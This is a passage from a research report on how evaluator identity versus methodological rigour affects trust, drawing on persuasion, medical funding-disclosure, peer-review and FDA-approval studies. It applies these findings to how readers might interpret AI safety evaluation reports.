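The meta-analysis gives less support to the idea that people rely less on the source when they have a personal stake. Among people with prior attitudes, the effect of source credibility was 0.33 for topics that affected them and 0.31 for other topics. Among people without prior attitudes, the effects were 0.73 and 0.62, but the 0.73 came from only two sets of data. Experimenters rarely varied the strength of the arguments, so these figures can't show whether source or content matters more. Kumkale and colleagues included only experiments in which participants noticed the difference in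 credibility, so the averages would overstate the effect for evaluators whom the public can't tell apart.

Other researchers have also had mixed results with personal stakes. A dissertation, *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, calls the findings on whether a stake makes people weigh arguments impartially "somewhat unstable". It proposes that a stake has this effect only when people know little about the topic. Its two experiments gave some support to the broader idea of impartial processing.

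### Are there really two routes?

Kruglanski and Thompson think that a source and an argument are both evidence, and that people reason from them in the same way. Suppose an environmental specialist says that governments should ban freon because it destroys the ozone layer. One listener reasons that anything that destroys the ozone layer should be banned, and another reasons that whatever an expert says is true. Both go from an "if–then" belief to a conclusion. On this view, people who are tired or indifferent take in only simple evidence, whether it is a source or an argument. In the exam experiment, the source was a short description and the arguments took up most of a tape, so the experiment may have compared short evidence with long evidence rather than sources with arguments.

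A second criticism is that the finding that strong arguments persuade people who think about them is partly circular. Petty and colleagues chose their strong arguments from a set that had mostly produced favourable thoughts in an earlier test, and their weak ones from a set that had mostly produced counterarguments. The experiment still shows when people pay attention to arguments, but not that they can recognise a rigorous one. A badly designed safety test with reassuring statistics might well have counted as strong. *The Argumentative Structure Of Some Persuasive Appeal Variations* (2010) criticises persuasion researchers more broadly for neglecting the underlying structure of the arguments they use.

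People may also judge the source by its arguments. Reimer, Mata and Stoecklin (2004), in *The Use of Heuristics in Persuasion*, point out that in the exam experiment, how qualified the speaker seemed depended much more on the quality of his arguments than on how he was described. Students may have decided that he was an expert because he argued well, and then believed him because he was an expert. In their own study of 97 psychology students in Basel, better arguments improved attitudes to a change in the curriculum, partly by making the author seem more expert. This indirect effect tended to be stronger among students who felt they knew little about the subject.

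### Predictions for AI safety reports

None of these experiments used AI safety reports, so what follows is a prediction. The reports are technical and often ambiguous, and most readers have no settled opinion about the model in question, all of which make readers more likely to judge a report by its source.

People who see only a headline will probably judge the claim mostly by the evaluator's name. If they know little about AI, the effect of a credible evaluator compared with a non-credible one could be close to *d* = 0.75. Regular users may know a lot about chatbots but have no opinion on the safety of a new one, so the effect on them would be nearer 0.46. The name will probably matter less to people who have already made up their minds about the model. Its effect will probably fade within weeks unless the company keeps repeating the name.

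How much careful readers believe a safety claim should depend largely on how clear the report is. If the report makes it clear that the evaluator could not test the final safeguards, as happened to AISI with GPT-5.5, they should believe the claim less, whoever the evaluator is. Ten days of access is harder to interpret, and readers who can't tell whether that is enough will probably be more generous if they trust METR. Officials with a lot at stake but no technical help may want more than the evaluator's name but have nothing else they can use.

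Developers are an unusual source because people may consider them expert but not honest. *Multiple Source Characteristics and Persuasion* reports experiments in which argument quality affected attitudes when the source's traits conflicted in this way, but not when they were consistent. If the same is true of safety reports, better methods should help a distrusted developer more than a trusted institute. In the Bayesian calculation, however, a stronger test helped an honest evaluator more. An experiment that varied both the evaluator and the test could show which prediction is right.

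The format of the report may also matter. A 200-page system card could impress people by its length alone, just as six arguments may have seemed better than two. If Kruglanski and Thompson are right, an evaluator's name has an advantage partly because it is short, and a one-line grade for the quality of the testing could compete with it even among casual readers. The two-route theories also allow this, since readers could use the grade as a cue.

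## Do doctors and scientists judge research by its methods or by who is behind it?

Most of the people in the experiments on persuasion were students judging subjects they knew little about. Doctors and scientists are trained in research methods, which should help them tell a strong study from a weak one. In the most informative experiment, American doctors considered both a trial's methods and its funding, but gave more weight to the methods. A famous author's name had a very large effect on peer reviewers, the researchers who advise journals on what to publish.

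### American doctors and three invented drugs

*A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (Kesselheim and colleagues, 2012) varied both the rigour and the funding of drug trials. Of the 503 American internists (specialists in adult medicine) invited, 269 responded. Each read three abstracts of trials of invented drugs, one each for cholesterol, diabetes and angina. According to Science-Based Medicine, a blog that quotes the methods at length, the researchers told the doctors to assume that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved each drug and that academic physicians at established universities had written the abstracts for a leading journal.

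Each drug had nine abstracts, one for each combination of three levels of rigour and three funding statements. Scientific American's *Can the Source of Funding for Medical Research Affect the Results?* reproduces two descriptions of the lampytinib trial. The high-rigour version describes a 36-month trial at 12 centres that compared lampytinib with an established drug and counted heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths. The trial was double-blind, so neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking which drug. The low-rigour version describes a four-month trial in which everyone knew who was taking the drug and the researchers measured only cholesterol.

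Each abstract either had no funding statement, ended by crediting the National Institutes of Health (NIH, the US government's medical research agency), or ended by crediting a large drug company and said the lead author was a consultant to it. Each doctor saw each level of rigour and each of the three funding versions once. All the trials reported statistically significant benefits of similar size.

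The doctors rated each trial from 1 to 7 on several questions. Kesselheim and colleagues reported the results as odds ratios, which here are the odds of a higher score under one condition divided by the odds under another. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The exact figures below, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets, are from Walsh (2012), *Docs Don't Trust Pharma-Funded Studies*, and the approximate ones are from Scientific American.

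| Doctors' rating | High v. medium rigour | High v. low rigour | Industry funding v. no statement | NIH v. industry funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigour of the trial | 3.95 (2.81–5.55) | nearly 8 | 0.63 (0.46–0.87) | about 2 |
| Confidence in the results | 2.73 (1.95–3.82) | 5 to 6 | 0.71 (0.51–0.98) | about 2 |
| Willingness to prescribe | 3.07 (2.18–4.32) | nearly 5 | 0.68 (0.49–0.94) | about 2 |

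An odds ratio of 0.68 means 32% lower odds, not that doctors were 32% less likely to prescribe. If half the doctors would give a medium-rigour trial with no funding statement a score of at least 5 for willingness to prescribe, the ratios imply roughly the following shares for the other combinations. These take "nearly 5" as 4.8 and "about 2" as 2.

| | Industry funding | No statement | NIH funding |
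|---|---|---|---|
| Low rigour | 30% | 39% | 47% |
| Medium rigour | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| High rigour | 68% | 75% | 81% |

Moving from the weakest method to the strongest adds about 36 percentage points on average, and moving from the least trusted funder to the most trusted adds about 16. Rigour therefore outweighs identity in this experiment. But most of the effect of rigour comes from the step between medium and high. The step from low to medium adds only about 10 points, so these doctors would have been slightly more willing to prescribe a drug after a low-rigour NIH trial than after a medium-rigour industry one. If Kesselheim and colleagues had left out the high-rigour trials, they would probably have concluded that the funder mattered more.

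Doctors also rated the same trial design as less rigorous when a company had paid for the trial (odds ratio 0.63). An experimenter who asked people only how rigorous a study was, and treated their answers as a response to its methods, would miss this effect of funding.

Kesselheim and colleagues argue that doubts about a funder are less appropriate when a trial is double-blind and well controlled, because a conflict of interest then has less room to affect the results. If doctors agreed, they would discount industry-funded trials less as rigour rose. The earlier Bayesian calculation predicts that they would discount them more, because a good test is more informative when an honest evaluator runs it. The doctors showed no sign of either pattern. Tests of whether the effect of funding changed with rigour gave P values from 0.56 to 0.87, above the usual 0.05 threshold for evidence of a difference.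 But with 269 people rating three abstracts each, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate change.

The experiment probably also understates how much identity can matter. Every trial was run by university doctors, appeared in a leading journal and tested an approved drug, so even the industry-funded ones had respectable associations. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of funding, because the industry statement also disclosed that the lead author was a paid consultant, and doctors may have objected to either or both.

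### Two trials that found no clear discount

Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, used 75 published abstracts of real industry-funded drug trials, all with favourable conclusions. They translated the abstracts into French and replaced the drugs' names with labels such as "experimental treatment A". Each of 354 French general practitioners read one abstract. A third saw no funding statement, a third saw the name of the company that funded the trial, and a third saw both the company's name and the trial authors' financial ties to it.

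Average confidence in the conclusions, on a scale from 0 to 10, was 3.6 with no disclosure statement, 3.8 when the statement named only the funder, and 3.2 when it also listed the authors' ties. None of these differences was statistically significant. Ratings of how beneficial the treatment seemed dropped the most, from 5.0 with no statement to 4.1 with the full disclosure, but that drop also fell just short of significance.

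Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, asked Dutch psychiatrists to judge an invented antipsychotic, "vinquerine", from an abstract. The abstract either disclosed industry funding and a consultancy or disclosed neither, and it reported either a positive or a negative result. Of the 395 psychiatrists who completed the survey, 393 passed an attention check and were included in the analysis. On a ten-point scale, credibility averaged 4.64 with the disclosure and 4.76 without it, a difference that chance could easily explain.

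These results may be fairly close to the American one, though they seem to contradict it. A standard conversion turns the American odds ratio for confidence, 0.71, into a fall of about 0.19 standard deviations, which would be about half a point on the French scale and 0.4 points on the Dutch one. The French estimate for the full disclosure, which most resembles the American statement, was a fall of 0.4 points, with a confidence interval from a fall of 1.3 to a rise of 0.4. The Dutch interval ran from a fall of 0.47 to a rise of 0.28. Neither trial can therefore rule out a discount as large as the American one. Buffel du Vaure and colleagues planned the French trial to detect an effect of half a standard deviation, and say that they can't exclude a smaller one.

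If the effects did differ, the wording and design could explain much of the difference. The American doctors saw three funding statements in a row, so the contrast was easy to notice, while the French and Dutch doctors saw one abstract each. The Dutch version attributed the consultancy to the second author rather than the lead author, and the company, "Olevy Pharmaceuticals", was fictional, so it had no reputation. Neither European trial had a publicly funded version, which is where the American experiment found its largest differences. Leaving out a funding statement also doesn't tell readers that a trial was independent. Tijdink and colleagues suggest that psychiatrists may have assumed that industry pays for any trial of a new antipsychotic, in which case both groups would have lowered their trust by the same amount.

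The samples also differed. The French doctors taught or supervised students part-time, or took part in research, and half of them received no visits from drug company representatives. They may have been sceptical of every abstract, as their average score of 3.6 suggests. Tijdink and colleagues think internists may be more critical of industry than psychiatrists. Yet the Dutch psychiatrists were suspicious in principle, giving an average of 8.0 out of 10 to the statement that a drug company can influence a study's results. Either they did not apply this view to the abstract they read, or they did not notice the disclosure.

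A larger contrast between sources can produce a clearer effect. *Knowledge of ghostwriting and financial conflicts-of-interest reduces the perceived credibility*, a paper on hidden authorship, describes an earlier experiment on readers of the *BMJ*, a medical journal. They received a paper on shingles whose authors were described as either employees of a fictional drug company or clinicians with no competing interests. Readers found the employees' version less valid and less believable.

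The Dutch psychiatrists did respond strongly to the result itself, rating the negative trial 0.81 points more credible than the positive one (5.10 against 4.29). This gap was not larger when a company had paid for the trial (P = 0.99 for the interaction), so they don't seem to have treated the negative result as an admission against interest. Tijdink and colleagues suspect that psychiatrists know journals publish too many positive results, and so distrust such results whoever reports them. The negative abstract also described important side effects, which may have made it seem more realistic. Since all four versions had the same methods, with the same deliberate flaws, the experiment can't show how the effect of funding compares with that of rigour.

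### Is the discount a mistake?

Jeffrey Drazen, then editor-in-chief of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, thought the American doctors were wrong to mark down industry trials. In *Believe the Data* (2012), an editorial published alongside the experiment, he argued that a trial's validity should depend on its design, the quality of its data and analysis, and the fairness of its reporting. He pointed out that researchers with government grants also gain promotion and recognition from striking results, and said readers owe it to the patients who took part to believe the data and act on them.

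The evidence linking industry funding to favourable results is strong. Lundh and colleagues (2012) found this link in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a systematic review for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence. Scientific American cites a study by Ridker and Torres of cardiovascular trials published in three leading journals between 2000 and 2005. In that study, 65.5% of industry-funded drug trials favoured the newer treatment, compared with 39.5% of non-profit-funded ones. If both groups had tested equally promising drugs in equally fair comparisons, about 40% of the favourable industry results would have been unfavourable with non-profit funding. That estimate is probably too high, because companies may pay for trials mainly when they expect a favourable result.

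Personal payments to investigators also seem to be linked to positive results. *Financial ties of principal investigators and randomized controlled trial outcomes* compared 136 positive drug trials with 59 negative ones. The lead investigators had financial ties in 76% of the positive trials and 49% of the negative ones. After adjusting for who funded the trial, the odds of a positive result were 3.57 times as high when the lead investigator had financial ties. The American doctors therefore had some reason to react to the consultancy as well as the grant.

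Much of the bias in trials doesn't show in their methods. Readers would therefore miss it if they marked down only the trials whose methods looked biased, as Drazen could suggest in reply. Science-Based Medicine notes that several studies have rated the methods of industry trials as equal to or better than those of other trials, partly because regulators demand high standards. *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a post on NEJM's own blog, lists ways in which a randomised, blinded trial with a large sample can still mislead, most of which neither an abstract nor a full article has room to cover. The company may compare its drug with a weak alternative, replace the planned main outcome with a more flattering one, leave out side effects, or never publish the trials that went badly.

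Drazen's own list includes fair reporting, which readers usually can't observe, but they can see who funded a trial, and that is a reasonable stand-in as long as unfair reporting is more common in industry trials. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* accepts this reasoning but objects that a list of scandals can't show how much more common unfair reporting is, so nobody knows how much less to trust industry trials. The doctors were probably right to trust the results somewhat less. Their lower scores for the rigour of the methods are harder to defend, unless they took "rigour" to include things the abstract left out.

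Some of Drazen's critics judged his argument by its source. *A Healthy Dose of Skepticism Is Well Justified* (2012), an article in the consumer newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills, accused him of defending the drug companies because they were the journal's main advertisers. The Incidental Economist, "for irony's sake only", looked up the disclosures of Kesselheim and colleagues and found that three of the nine had received industry payments, which doesn't affect their argument any more than the advertising affects Drazen's.

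### Famous names in peer review

Peer reviewers are better placed to judge a paper than doctors reading abstracts, because they read the whole paper and are asked to find its faults. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, tested whether the author's name still affects reviewers' judgment. Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, had written a paper with his little-known former student Sabiou Inoua. Reviewers saw the paper with only Smith's name, only Inoua's, or no name.

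*Pandora's Box* describes the design in more detail. The researchers invited 3,300 people to review the paper, and 821 agreed. The name affected who agreed: 38.5% did when the invitation named Smith, 30.7% when it named nobody and 28.5% when it named Inoua. This could have distorted the reviews, because people attracted by a famous name may be more generous. The researchers therefore took people whose invitation had named nobody and randomly assigned each of them to one of the three versions.

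Reviewers saw the same paper, but 23% recommended rejection when it carried Smith's name, 48% when it carried no name and 65% when it carried Inoua's. Changing only the name from Smith to Inoua raised the rejection rate by 42 percentage points.

This evidence covers only one paper and one pair of authors, and the gap between them was extreme, with about 54,000 citations for Smith and 42 for Inoua. Few journals would ever have to choose between equally good papers by two such authors, and a moderately well-known name is likely to have a much smaller effect.

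Tomkins and colleagues (2017) tested a more ordinary range of names on many more papers at WSDM 2017, a computer science conference on web search and data mining. Two reviewers who could see the authors' names and two who could not assessed each of 500 papers, according to *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*. *The present and future of peer review* reports that reviewers who saw the names were more likely to recommend accepting papers from famous authors, top universities and top companies. Both kinds of reviewer judged the same papers, so differences in quality can't easily explain the result, though *The role of author identities in peer review* notes that other researchers have raised concerns about the design and statistical methods.

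A drug company's name made American doctors trust a trial less, but a leading technology company's name seems to have helped a computer science paper. This may be because doctors have seen drug companies hide bad results, while computer scientists perhaps see a leading technology company mainly as a place where able people work.

Other experiments have found much less bias. *The role of geographic bias in knowledge diffusion* reports that when researchers changed the country on an abstract from a poor one to a rich one, English clinicians rated the strength of the evidence only 1.35 points higher out of 100, a difference that could have been due to chance. Their ratings of relevance rose by about 4.5 points. *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review* warns that controlled experiments on prestige are few, often cover a single journal or conference, and can reach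 incompatible conclusions.

### Why method wins in one setting and prestige in another

Part of the contrast comes from what the researchers chose to vary. Huber and colleagues used a single paper, and Tomkins and colleagues compared two sets of reviews of the same papers. Neither experiment can show that prestige outweighs quality, because neither measured how much a better paper would have changed the verdicts. A serious error in the proofs might have more effect than Smith's name. Of these researchers, only Kesselheim and colleagues varied both method and identity, and they found that method had the larger effect.

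In that experiment, the methods were also unusually easy to judge. Medical schools teach students to look for randomisation, blinding, long follow-up and outcomes that matter to patients, and the abstracts stated these in a few lines. Reviewers of an economics paper have no such checklist. They have to decide whether its assumptions are sensible and its contribution important, and competent people disagree about both. As with the ambiguous description of the answering machine, the source can shape how even careful readers interpret the text. A reviewer who meets an odd assumption may suppose there is a good reason for it if the named author is Smith, but that it is a mistake if the named author is Inoua.

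The names also carried different information, since an author's fame is mostly evidence of ability, while a funder or a consultancy is mostly evidence about motives. Reviewers seem to respond more to evidence of ability. *The impact of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John et al., 2019), a randomised trial with real reviewers of real manuscripts at a medical journal, found that disclosing the authors' conflicts of interest had no effect on any rating of quality, even though the reviewers considered such conflicts important and believed they could correct for them. UCSF's *Conflict of Interest Statements Don't Affect Peer Review* (2019), a university news report on the trial, which covered nearly 1,500 papers, suggests that reviewers had no clear guidance on how much a conflict should count. They may also have felt that they didn't need to consider the authors' motives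 because they could read the whole paper, which would be reasonable only if the paper contained everything relevant.

NIH funding may convey both kinds of information. The agency has no product to sell. Scientific American adds that many NIH review panels fund only about the top 10% of proposals, so the agency's name can serve as a "badge of excellence". This could be why the gap between NIH and industry funding was larger than the gap between industry funding and no statement.

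Experts reading an AI safety report probably resemble the economics reviewers more than the internists. AI testing has few signs of quality as widely understood as "randomised" and "double-blind", so even specialists may rely on the evaluator's name instead.

Well-known scientists behave as though their names help their submissions. *Nudging science towards fairer evaluations* examined 156,015 submissions to 57 physics journals whose publisher had begun to encourage, but not require, authors to remove their names. The most-cited first authors were less likely than others to do so.

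## What do people take a drug regulator's approval to mean?

The American doctors who rated invented drug trials were told to assume that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved each drug. In ordinary practice, many doctors and nearly all patients see the approval and never read the trials behind it. The FDA has been approving drugs for more than sixty years, and researchers have found that many people, including some professionals, think approval guarantees more than it does.

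### How the FDA came to be believed

From 1938, US law required companies to show the FDA that a new drug was safe, but an application took effect after 60 days unless the agency objected. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the safety evidence was poor and kept asking for more, which restarted the 60 days each time. Doctors abroad then linked the drug to severe birth defects, and the company withdrew its application. American newspapers reported the story in July 1962, and that October Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments.

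The new law ended automatic approval, so a company could no longer sell a new drug until the FDA approved it. It also required companies to prove that their drugs worked. This requirement went well beyond the problem that had prompted Congress to act, because thalidomide had been a failure of safety, not efficacy. According to *Special FDA designations for drug development* (Michaeli, Michaeli and colleagues, 2023), the standard of safety and efficacy has stayed the same since 1962, although Congress has added several faster routes to approval.

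The FDA also sees evidence that doctors do not. Companies must submit their trial data, and the agency's own staff reanalyse them. *Association of the FDA Amendment Act with trial registration* cites a study of trials of antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004. Journals had published only 70% of the trials submitted to the FDA, and trials with positive results were more likely to be published. Some trials that the FDA considered negative or neutral were published as positive.

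*Publication Bias in Antipsychotic Trials* describes a similar gap for iloperidone, a schizophrenia drug. The FDA's reviews showed that it often did significantly worse than established drugs, but readers could not have learned this from the journal articles. Even a psychiatrist who had read every article would have known less about the drug than the FDA, which is a good reason to defer to the agency. The FDA still approved iloperidone in 2009, because a new drug does not have to be as good as existing ones.

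The political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues in *Reputation and Power* (2010) that the FDA's influence comes from its reputation as well as its legal powers. Companies, doctors, scientists, politicians and patients judge the agency by different qualities, including its technical competence, its willingness to protect the public and the fairness of its procedures. Because companies expect the FDA to be strict, they design trials to suit it and abandon weak drugs before applying. The agency's efforts to protect its reputation can make it cautious, since the public is far more likely to notice an approved drug that harms people than a good drug that arrives late.

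Carpenter's evidence is mainly historical, so it can't separate the effect of the FDA's name from the effect of its reviews. The two developed together. For example, Kelsey's refusal made the agency famous and was also a sound judgement about weak evidence.

### What the public thinks approval guarantees

Approval means the FDA judges that a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. Michaeli and colleagues point out that the agency has to weigh inconclusive evidence, missing data and unstudied patient groups. It can overrule its outside advisers, as it did in 2021 when it approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab.

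In an experiment with a national sample of 2,944 US adults, Schwartz and Woloshin (2011) found that 39% thought the FDA approves only "extremely effective" drugs, and 25% thought it approves only drugs without serious side effects (summarised in Global Family Doctor's *Communicating uncertainties about prescription drugs to the public*).

The participants also chose between two cholesterol drugs, one that had only lowered cholesterol and one that had reduced heart attacks. With no explanation, 59% chose the drug that reduced heart attacks, compared with 71% of those who had read a brief note that a better test result does not always mean better health. In a choice between two heartburn drugs, a note that it takes time to establish a new drug's safety raised the share who chose the older one from 34% to 53%. Telling people which kind of drug to ask for had no further effect.

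Both drugs in each pair had the same regulator's approval, so these changes came only from the information about the evidence. Many participants seem to have overlooked differences in the evidence because nobody had explained why they mattered. A brief note would have had little effect if they had not cared about the evidence.

### What "breakthrough" adds

Since 2012 the FDA has been able to designate a drug a "breakthrough therapy" if preliminary evidence suggests that it could substantially improve on existing treatments for a serious condition. The company then gets more advice and attention from FDA staff while it develops the drug, which still needs approval in the usual way.

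*A Randomized Trial Testing US Food and Drug Administration "Breakthrough" Language* (Krishnamurti et al., 2015) tested the effect of the word "breakthrough". According to AJMC's *Dissecting the Patient Perception of FDA's Breakthrough Designation* (2015), the researchers recruited 597 Americans online and showed each of them one of five descriptions of a lung cancer drug that had won conditional approval because it shrank tumours. One description gave only the facts, including that the drug met the breakthrough criteria, without using the term, and two others each added a single word to those facts.

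| Description | Thought the drug very or completely effective | Thought the evidence strong or extremely strong |
|---|---|---|
| Facts only | 11% | 43% |
| Facts plus "promising" | 23% | 59% |
| Facts plus "breakthrough" | 25% | 63% |

Calling the drug a "breakthrough" more than doubled the share of participants who thought it highly effective, although the evidence was the same. Calling it "promising", which is not an official category, had nearly as much effect. Fewer people wrongly believed the drug had been proven to save lives when they read one of the last two descriptions, which included an explanation that the approval was, or might be, contingent on further evidence. When participants had to choose a drug for a potentially deadly condition, 92% preferred one called a "breakthrough" to one that merely met the criteria.

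Physicians make some of the same mistakes. Deak (2016), in *What Do Doctors Know About FDA Drug Approval Standards*, describes a survey in which Kesselheim and colleagues found major gaps in the knowledge of 692 physicians. Fierce Pharma's *What does 'breakthrough' mean to docs and consumers* reports that 77% of physicians thought the "breakthrough" designation meant there was "high-quality evidence" that a drug was more effective than current treatments.

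Pharmacists knew more than physicians but were not much more sceptical. *Pharmacists' Knowledge and Perceptions of FDA Approval Standards* (Herink, Johnston and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey that asked American clinical pharmacists the same questions as the physicians. Of those who answered, 78% got at least two of three questions about breakthrough evidence right, compared with 46% of the physicians. Two thirds knew that preliminary evidence was enough for the designation. Yet 63% were fairly or very certain that a breakthrough drug was a major advance, and 89% chose a drug called a "breakthrough" over one described by the definition of the term. On approval in general, 42% thought it meant that a drug was as effective as others for the same condition, which the example of iloperidone shows is wrong.

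Only 226 pharmacists (9.6% of those invited) answered, and those interested in the subject may have been more likely to reply. Herink and colleagues also concede that the choice between the two drugs was a false dilemma, since both descriptions referred to the same standard. A pharmacist forced to pick one could reasonably have guessed that the drug with the official label was better.

*Premarket Pivotal Trial End Points and Postmarketing Requirements for FDA Breakthrough Therapies* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2024) examined the evidence behind all 157 original breakthrough approvals from 2013 to 2023. In 113 of them, the main trials measured success only by surrogate markers, which are laboratory results or scans that stand in for how patients feel, function or survive. Mooghali and colleagues call this two thirds, but it is 72%.

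| Type of approval | Total | Surrogate markers only | FDA required a later study to confirm the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerated | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| Traditional | 105 | 61 | 4 |

The 57 drugs that won traditional approval on surrogate markers are the most worrying, because the FDA did not require follow-up studies to confirm that they help patients and may never learn whether they do. Accelerated approvals do require such studies, but by January 2024 companies had met the requirement for only half of these approvals, though some were recent.

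How much this matters depends on the marker. Clearing the virus from the blood is a good sign that a hepatitis C treatment has worked, but tumour shrinkage often predicts survival poorly. Mooghali and colleagues also cite research in which cancer drugs with the breakthrough designation improved survival more than those without it. People who expect more from a breakthrough drug may therefore be right on average, but they are wrong to think that the benefit has already been proved.

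### How a regulator's doubts get lost

Regulators often know how weak the evidence for a drug is, but a yes-or-no verdict does not convey this. *Communication of anticancer drug benefits and related uncertainties to patients and clinicians* found that European regulators' doubts about cancer drugs rarely reached doctors or patients. For example, assessors at the European Medicines Agency could not agree on whether to approve atezolizumab for a cancer of the urinary tract. In one trial, the drug had not improved survival compared with chemotherapy. The official information for doctors and patients did not mention the assessors' concerns about whether the drug worked.

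For *Patient Perspectives on Approval Speed vs Evidentiary Certainty* (2026), Forrest, Aggarwal and colleagues interviewed 30 American women with breast cancer. Almost all knew that the FDA approves cancer drugs, but few knew there was more than one route to approval. Many took approval to mean that a drug was safe and effective or that its benefits outweighed its risks. Others thought it meant the drug "helps most people" or was better than the standard treatment.

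Many of the women would accept weak evidence if they had run out of options, or if a drug might give them another ten or twenty years. They wanted more certainty if other treatments existed or the likely gain was small. Actual approvals rarely fit these preferences. Forrest and colleagues cite an analysis of 42 breast cancer approvals over two decades, in which 41% had shown improved survival, typically by 2.8 months, and 14% had shown better quality of life. Several women compared taking an approved but uncertain drug to being in a clinical trial, which is a fair description of accelerated approval.

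The women coped with the uncertainty by relying on their doctors. Hardwig described this kind of chain of trust, and the surveys of physicians suggest that doctors are a weak link in it, because many don't know what standard the FDA has applied. Forrest and colleagues recruited through support groups, and 19 of the 30 women had degrees, so other patients may know even less about approval.

### Efficacy, approval and endorsement in one experiment

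*Factors Associated With US Adults' Likelihood of Accepting COVID-19 Vaccination* (Kreps, Prasad and colleagues, 2020) reports a conjoint experiment that compared how a regulator's verdict, an endorsement and the vaccine's own qualities affected people's choices. In July 2020, before any vaccine was available, 1,971 US adults each saw five pairs of invented vaccines and chose one from each pair, or neither. The main effects are below.

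| Change in the vaccine's profile | Change in the probability of choosing it (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 90% effective instead of 50% | +16 |
| From China instead of the US | −13 |
| Endorsed by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) instead of President Trump | +9 |
| 70% effective instead of 50% | +7 |
| Severe side effects in 1 in 1,000,000 people instead of 1 in 10,000 | +7 |
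| Endorsed by the World Health Organization (WHO) instead of President Trump | +6 |
| Emergency authorisation instead of full FDA approval | −3 |

Efficacy had the largest effect, but that result depends on the range of efficacy compared and on the question participants were asked. The CDC's endorsement mattered slightly more than an increase in efficacy from 50% to 70%. When participants separately rated how likely they would be to take each vaccine, raising efficacy from 50% to 90% increased that likelihood by 9 points, the CDC's endorsement increased it by 7, and Chinese origin reduced it by 10.

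This result also doesn't show that rigour outweighs identity. Each profile stated the vaccine's efficacy as a fact, so participants had no reason to ask how good the trial was. The type of authorisation is the closest thing to a measure of rigour, because the FDA can grant an emergency authorisation on less evidence than full approval. Authorisation type had the smallest effect in the table. People may not care much about the standard of proof, or they may have thought that a regulator's judgement added little once they knew how well the vaccine worked and how often it caused harm. Outside an experiment, they would know those figures only because someone they trusted had checked them. Every vaccine also had some form of FDA authorisation, so the experiment can't show how people would have treated one that had none.

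For *Assessing WHO's influence* (2025), Matsumura, Singh and colleagues showed hypothetical vaccines to people in Canada, Japan and the US in November 2020. Any combination of the CDC, the WHO, Oxford University and the Gates Foundation could endorse a vaccine, and participants said how soon they would take each one. The figures below are coefficients from their statistical model, with the signs reversed so that a higher number means greater willingness to take the vaccine early. The last column adds up the coefficients for the four separate endorsements.

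| Country | 90% effective instead of 50% | CDC endorsement | WHO endorsement | All four endorsements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| Canada | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| Japan | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.39 |

No single endorsement had as large an effect as the increase in efficacy, but the four combined had a larger effect in every country. Matsumura and colleagues describe the effect of the WHO's endorsement in Canada as comparable to that of the increase in efficacy, though by their coefficients it was little more than half as large.

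Endorsements also partly substituted for one another. In Canada and the US, the WHO's endorsement made a clear difference when none of the other three organisations had endorsed the vaccine, but no detectable difference when all three had. This is roughly how people should respond under Goldman's principle if the four organisations were relying on the same trials. The participants could not have known whether they were, so they may just have felt that one or two respected names were enough.

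### When an agency's name loses force

The CDC's endorsement might have a very different effect today. *One Year In* (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and de Beaumont Foundation, 2026), a poll of 2,205 US adults, found that 50% said they trusted the CDC's health recommendations, down from 77% a year earlier. Trust fell from 92% to 34% among Democrats but rose from 63% to 67% among Republicans. *Americans' opinion of the CDC hits record low* (Adkins, 2026) reports a September 2026 Gallup poll in which 26% rated the agency excellent or good, compared with 66% in 2003. KFF (2026), a health research organisation, found that trust in the CDC held steady in the first half of 2026 after large falls since 2020.

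The split between the parties suggests that people were reacting to who ran the agency, whose leadership had changed with the administration. But the agency's conduct had changed too, so the fall in trust was not only a response to who its leaders were. In the Harvard poll, 68% thought leaders' personal beliefs had too much influence on federal health recommendations, and 61% thought cuts to programmes had gone too far. In the earlier Bayesian calculation, the complaint about personal beliefs is a reason to lower *r*, the agency's honesty in the broad sense, and cuts could also lower *d*, its ability to detect a hazard.

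These polls are weaker evidence about the FDA, because the CDC mainly gives advice and does not approve drugs. In KFF's *Most Aren't Confident in the CDC and FDA to Make Recommendations* (2026), 56% of adults had little or no confidence in federal agencies such as these two to make recommendations about childhood vaccine schedules. The question grouped the two agencies together and concerned an unusually political subject. Someone who distrusts the FDA on vaccines may still take an approved cholesterol drug without hesitation.

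### What carries over to AI testing

People would probably read too much into an official verdict on an AI model in the same way. "Tested by a government institute" is as short as "FDA-approved", and most readers would know even less about the standard behind it. The drug experiments also suggest that a sentence on what the test did not establish could correct some of the false impressions if it appeared next to the verdict.

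An AI evaluator would have a harder time earning a reputation like the FDA's. A company could not sell a drug in the US if it kept its trials from the FDA, but Anthropic reportedly released Claude Mythos 5.1 without any testing by AISI. Kelsey became famous because she could hold up a drug's sale, and an evaluator without that power has fewer chances to show that it is willing to say no. Laws could give evaluators more authority, for example through licensing, but the reputation would still take time to build.

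The FDA also gets trial data that companies would prefer not to publish, and it releases many of its own reviews. Mooghali and colleagues could examine 157 approvals because the documents were public. An AI evaluator such as METR depends on the developer for access, and the developer can keep the best evidence out of the published report. Outsiders are therefore much less likely to catch an AI evaluator's mistakes than the FDA's.

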